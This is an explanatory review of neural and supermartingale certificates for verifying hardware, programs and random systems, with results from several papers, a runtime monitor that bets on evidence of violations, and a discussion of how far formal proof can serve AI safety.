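The 2025 method solved 554 tasks and nuXmv solved 540, so the main advantage is speed. On the combined properties, it needed 56 seconds per task to solve as many as nuXmv did in five hours. Every other tool ran out of time on 18% of those tasks. The conventional tools are still better for safety alone.

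The new method also failed on some tasks that other tools could solve. On a design that controls the timing of a data bus, it proved 4 of 20 safety properties, while ABC, nuXmv and rIC3 proved all 20. It solved none of the 16 liveness tasks for a load-store design, although the 2024 method solved 15. Most failures came from Gurobi, which crashed, made numerical errors or found no solution under the settings used. Using Z3 as the learner instead raised the share of solved tasks to 96%, but Gurobi was about seven times faster on the tasks it solved.

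In this second comparison, the 2024 method solved 172 of its original 194 tasks, down from 180. It now solved 9 of the 10 VGA tasks but only 3 of the 14 LCD controller tasks, all of which it had solved before. The results of gradient descent probably depend a good deal on settings and chance. Both papers use textbook designs, so their findings may not carry over to industrial chips.

### Proofs by networks and proofs about networks

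Six of the seven papers use learning to help prove something about another system, such as an equation, a program or a chip. That system does not have to contain a neural network. For example, a network can supply a proof that a buffer keeps emptying, even if the network is useless for anything else.

Only *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* proves that neural networks are safe, and those networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each in the harder problems and 32 in the easiest. In one problem, the network had to keep a car close to the one ahead without hitting it. Bacci and colleagues first tried boxes, which caused false alarms. Octagons tracked the gap between the cars but also their position on the road, which grows forever, so the computation never reached a fixpoint. A template chosen by hand, which tracked the gap but ignored position, avoided the false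 alarms and reached a fixpoint.

With this template, the tool proved 20 of 22 controllers safe for unlimited time. When the sensor readings could be wrong by up to 0.05, it proved only 5 of 22 safe. The others may also be safe, because the tool had a 300-second limit and its larger sets can cause false alarms. The proofs also assume that the car ahead always drives at 28 metres per second, so they do not apply if it brakes.

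None of the seven papers proves that a large neural network is safe. A solver that checks a certificate for a neural controller has to analyze both the controller and the certificate, and checking is already the slow part for tiny networks. In *Neural Termination Analysis*, Giacobbe and colleagues called their seven-neuron networks "laughably small" beside those used for language, and expected larger ones to become hard to check before they became hard to train. One way to make the task easier is to train the controller with the proof in mind. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train neural controllers to have certified invariants.

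## Guarantees for random systems, and the case for proof in AI safety

A ranking function has to fall at every step, which is too strict for a system with randomness. A robot on a slippery floor could slip backwards at every step forever, although the probability of this is zero. A supermartingale certificate allows for some backward slips because it only has to fall on average.

### The expected-decrease condition

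More exactly, a supermartingale certificate is a function f of the system's state that meets an expected-decrease condition. In every state x of some region, the expected value of f after the next step must be at most f(x) + l(x). The limit l(x) depends on the property being proved, and is negative where f must fall on average and zero where f must only not rise on average. Most certificates must also be non-negative, and some need particular values in certain states, such as a high value in all unsafe states.

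*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the condition with a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops once it is within 1 unit. Each step moves it 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 or back with probability 1/4. If f is the distance to the target, the average change in f per step is 3/4 × (−0.01) + 1/4 × 0.01 = −0.005. Distance cannot fall below zero, so the robot reaches its target with probability 1. Covering the 9 units at an average of 0.005 per step takes 1,800 steps on average.

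Suppose a slope runs between distances 7 and 3 and is steepest at 5. The probability of slipping back becomes 1/4 + a·b(x), where a is the strength of the effect and b(x) rises from 0 at the edges of the slope to 1 at its steepest point. The average change is then −0.005 + 0.02·a·b(x), so the condition fails on the slope for any a above 0.

The robot may still arrive, since a broken certificate removes the proof but doesn't show that the requirement fails. With a = 0.1, the robot slips 35% of the time at the steepest point but still gains 0.003 per step there on average. With a = 0.5, it drifts backwards around the steepest point. It would still get across eventually with probability 1, but would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps on average, so a guarantee that something happens "eventually" can be worthless in practice.

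### From stopping to any omega-regular property

In *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (2021), Abate, Giacobbe and Roy used neural networks as certificates that a program with random choices stops. Neustroev and colleagues trace neural certificates for random systems back to this work. Abate, Edwards and colleagues then turned to probability bounds in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023).

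In 2024, Abate and colleagues extended supermartingale certificates to all omega-regular properties. An automaton reduces each property to one or more pairs of sets of states, A and B. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely many times or B infinitely many times. For the property "every request is eventually answered", A could be the states where a request is waiting and B the states where an answer arrives.

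The certificate must fall by at least a fixed amount on average in the part of A outside B. It may rise by a limited amount in B, but may not rise on average anywhere else. If a run kept visiting A but stopped visiting B, the value would have to keep falling with nothing to raise it again, which is impossible for a non-negative function.

One example starts with x at 0 and tosses a coin. On heads, x counts up through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and on tails it goes through −1, −3, −5 and so on. The requirement is that x is even infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Every run satisfies this, but each half holds with probability only 1/2. Earlier certificates could prove such a property only if one half held with probability 1. The new certificate assigns 1 to odd numbers and 0 to even numbers, with A as the non-negative numbers and B as the even ones. Its value falls after every positive odd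 number, rises only after even ones, and stays at 1 on the negative side.

To find certificates automatically, the tool assumes a linear formula with unknown coefficients and uses the solver Z3 to find coefficients that work. It can look for a controller at the same time. In one test, a room had to stay near 295 kelvin while it was 280 outside. In about four seconds, the tool found a heating rule and a proof that the temperature eventually stays between 292 and 298. All 11 tests took under 30 seconds, but each specification was about a single quantity, such as one temperature.

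### Probability bounds

Many useful systems meet their specification only most of the time. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) showed how to turn a certificate that a property holds with probability 1 into a lower bound on the probability that it holds in such systems. They add a region I and a second function, V₀, which is non-negative, does not rise on average inside I, and is at least 1 outside it. A non-negative quantity that starts at 0.3 and never rises on average can reach 1 with probability at most 0.3, so the starting value of V₀ limits the probability of ever leaving I. If the original certificate works inside I, the property holds with probability at least 1 minus the starting value of V₀.

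A gambler starts with $10 and bets until the money runs out, winning $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise losing $1 on each bet. The exact probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703. I is the set of all amounts below some ceiling y. Inside I, the distance from the current amount x to the ceiling, y − x, falls by 0.02 per bet on average, so the gambler eventually either goes broke or reaches the ceiling. V₀ is the probability of reaching the ceiling before going broke. With a ceiling of $50, the proven lower bound on the probability of ruin is 0.62. Ceilings of $100 and $200 raise it to 0.66 and 0.6702.

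A lower bound on the probability that a property fails also gives an upper bound on the probability that it holds. For a gambler who starts with $50, the researchers showed that the probability of eventually staying above $100 without ever dropping below $10 is between 0.80 and 0.81.

### Continuous time and neural controllers

These results apply to systems that change in steps. Physical systems change continuously, and checking them at intervals can miss effects of the noise. Suppose a quantity would grow at a rate of 0.4 without noise, and the noise is proportional to its size. Its typical growth rate is then 0.4 − σ²/2, where σ is the strength of the noise. With σ = 1, the rate is −0.1, so the noise makes almost every run shrink towards zero.

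Neustroev and colleagues replaced the expected change per step with an expected rate of change that includes this effect. Their certificates prove that a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe region and then stays in the target. The probabilities come from the same inequality as before. If the certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least 10 wherever the system is unsafe, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least 0.9.

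They trained a certificate for a pendulum under a neural controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The controller had to swing the pendulum up from near the bottom into the upper half and keep it there, while random noise disturbed its speed. They also trained one for a pair of randomly fluctuating quantities under a simple hand-written controller. In both tests, the specification required a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the target safely and at least 0.9 of staying there. Training succeeded on both systems, with an average of 3.2 checks of about 15 seconds for the pendulum and 11.2 checks of about 21 seconds for the other system.

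The checker divides all possible states into small boxes and computes limits on the certificate that hold throughout each box, so the proof covers every state, including those between the training points. But a 90% guarantee would be far too weak for an aircraft, and both systems have only two variables.

### Does every true property have a certificate?

A proof rule is sound if any certificate that passes the checks proves the property, and complete if every system with the property has such a certificate. The 2024 rule is sound but not complete, so it can fail to prove the property for a system that has it.

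Giacobbe wrote *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) with Abate, Ichtchenko and Roy to close this gap. Their example is a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. While the gambler is in debt, the coin is slightly unfair, for example with a 45% chance of winning. The question is whether the gambler will eventually be in debt forever.

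The answer is yes, with probability 1. A fair game always leads to debt eventually. With a 45% chance of winning, the probability of ever getting back to zero from debt is at most 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each fall into debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of being permanent, so one of them eventually will be.

The older certificates cannot prove this. They fall by a fixed amount on average, which also puts a finite limit on the average time, as it did for the robot. In a fair game, the average time until the gambler first goes into debt is infinite, so no such certificate exists.

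For each pair A and B, the new method needs an absorbing region J outside A, from which the probability of returning to A is always below some fixed number less than 1. Despite the name, the system can leave J. The proof must show that the system keeps reaching B or J with probability 1, unless it leaves the invariant I. Reaching B infinitely often satisfies the pair. So does reaching J infinitely often, because each visit gives the system a fresh chance of never returning to A, so at some point it stops returning.

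This reduces a complicated requirement on infinite runs to simpler questions about reaching a region or staying in one. In the casino example, A is the region where the gambler is solvent, B is empty and J is the region where the gambler is in debt. To prove that a solvent gambler reaches debt, the researchers use the gambler's wealth plus 1 as the certificate. This value does not fall on average, but half the time it drops by 1, which is enough to apply a rule that other researchers had developed for proving that random programs stop.

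Suitable regions exist for every omega-regular property that holds with probability 1. For a property that holds with lower probability, the regions give a bound as close to the true value as desired. These results hold for any state space, but the full certificates are complete only when the states are finite or countably infinite, meaning that they can be listed one after another. Completeness therefore applies to a gambler's wealth in whole dollars but not to a pendulum's angle, which can be any real number. Extending it to such systems would require a complete rule for proving that they reach a region with probability 1.

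### Existing is not the same as being easy to find

The completeness proof does not give a practical way to find certificates. It defines J as the states outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most 1/2, and computing those probabilities would be most of the work of finding a certificate. The researchers describe automating the search as an open question.

Existing tools search only among formulas of a chosen shape, such as straight lines or polynomials. The exact function for the gambler with the 51% coin is exponential, so a polynomial can only approximate it. In a related example, raising the polynomial's degree from 2 to 5 steadily tightened the bounds, but higher degrees make the search harder. As with neural certificates, a failed search doesn't show whether the property holds.

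In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) propose getting certificates from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. This often involves estimating a value function, the total future reward the controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. One of their two designs gives a reward in B and in states from which the system will never visit A or B again. They prove that a constant minus the value function is then a valid certificate if the property holds with probability 1 and the average time to reach a reward stays below a fixed limit.

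The proof covers continuous systems, but the experiments used only finite grid worlds. The researchers computed the value functions by solving equations instead of learning them. It is therefore unclear whether learned value functions would be accurate enough to pass the checks on large systems.

### Giacobbe's case for proof

In the proposal on Manifund, Giacobbe's team argues that future AI systems should be able to supply "formal proofs of probabilistic compliance with safety specifications". Applications include power grids, supply chains, robots and aircraft electronics. The team promises "mathematical certainty", but only about the probability that a system is safe, so a system proved safe with probability 0.9 could still fail one time in ten.

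In their paper, Giacobbe, Neustroev and Lukina also argue that guarantees that others can verify help build trust between a system, its users and regulators. The proposal does not discuss catastrophic risk, pauses in AI development or regulation, and ARIA's funding is not evidence of Giacobbe's views on these subjects.

The pendulum test shows why the team calls the "curse of dimensionality" its biggest challenge. The checker started with 400 intervals for each of two variables, or 160,000 boxes. With six variables, the same number of intervals per variable would produce about 4 × 10¹⁵ boxes. Better checkers may need far fewer, but nobody has shown that these methods work for a system as large as a power grid.

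### When the model does not match the world

A general objection to formal verification in AI safety is that the model may be wrong. The robot's model, for example, would be wrong if the real floor sloped.

The 2026 monitoring paper is a partial answer. The monitor watches the real system and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the certificate's expected-decrease condition no longer holds. A single slip proves nothing, because the robot slips a quarter of the time even on flat ground. The monitor therefore has to add up evidence, and it does this by betting:

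1. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each step.
2. In the robot example, a slip scores +3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875.
3. On flat ground these cancel out on average. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 30 steps.
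4. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. For a 5% limit, this is 20.

The threshold comes from the same inequality as the probability bounds. While the certificate holds, the wealth cannot grow on average, so the probability that it ever rises from 1 to 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs.

The stakes depend on past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared monitors that give equal weight to all the scores they keep, favour recent scores, or favour scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs each monitor flagged after a change to the system. In the last two rows, the system is a standard feedback controller whose signal the researchers weakened.

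| Change | Share of observations that break the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

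A monitor that favours nearby states helps most when the condition fails only in some places, because good behaviour elsewhere can otherwise hide the failure. Across 18 settings with such changes, it raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with under 30% for the other monitors. On systems with neural controllers and certificates, it did so in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for the basic test that the certificate does not rise on average.

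The absence of an alarm does not prove that the certificate still holds. The 5% weaker controller broke the condition at every observation, yet every monitor missed it in most runs. Small violations are hard to catch because, under the researchers' formula for guaranteed detection, halving the size of a violation quadruples the number of observations needed. A monitor also provides little information about places the system has not yet visited.

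Alarms can also come too late. With 12% heating loss, the median delay was 732 observations, and for the tanks with a burst probability of 0.45 it was 28,507. Such delays may be acceptable for a slow loss of heat, but not for a fault that causes a crash within seconds. Even a prompt alarm only indicates that the proof's assumptions no longer hold. The researchers leave the question of how the system should then protect or repair itself to future work.

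### Harms that are hard to specify

Monitoring does not help if the specification leaves out the harm. The robot's certificate depends only on its distance from the target, and the model contains no people, so the certificate would stay valid even if the robot ran over someone on the way. Other harms are hard to express as a formula. For example, there is no agreed way to compute from a chatbot's internal state whether it is manipulating a user.

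One reply is that a specification can be useful without covering every harm. Engineers can state precisely that two aircraft must stay a certain distance apart, or that a program must never write outside its own memory. Proving that a system meets such a requirement rules out one way it could fail, even if others remain. ARIA's turn towards security-critical software fits this narrower aim, because many security requirements are already precise.

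As another defence, Zeroth Research proposes that engineers write specifications others can audit. An outsider could then notice that the robot's specification does not mention people and ask for a better one. A controller that learned only from examples may have no such document to criticise.

Both replies are convincing for pendulums, chips and power grids, where engineers already work with numerical limits, but much weaker for general-purpose AI systems. An auditor can notice that a specification omits manipulation, but someone still has to define manipulation precisely enough for a solver to check for it. Omega-regular properties can express "the system never manipulates a user", but only once there is a test for which states count as manipulation.
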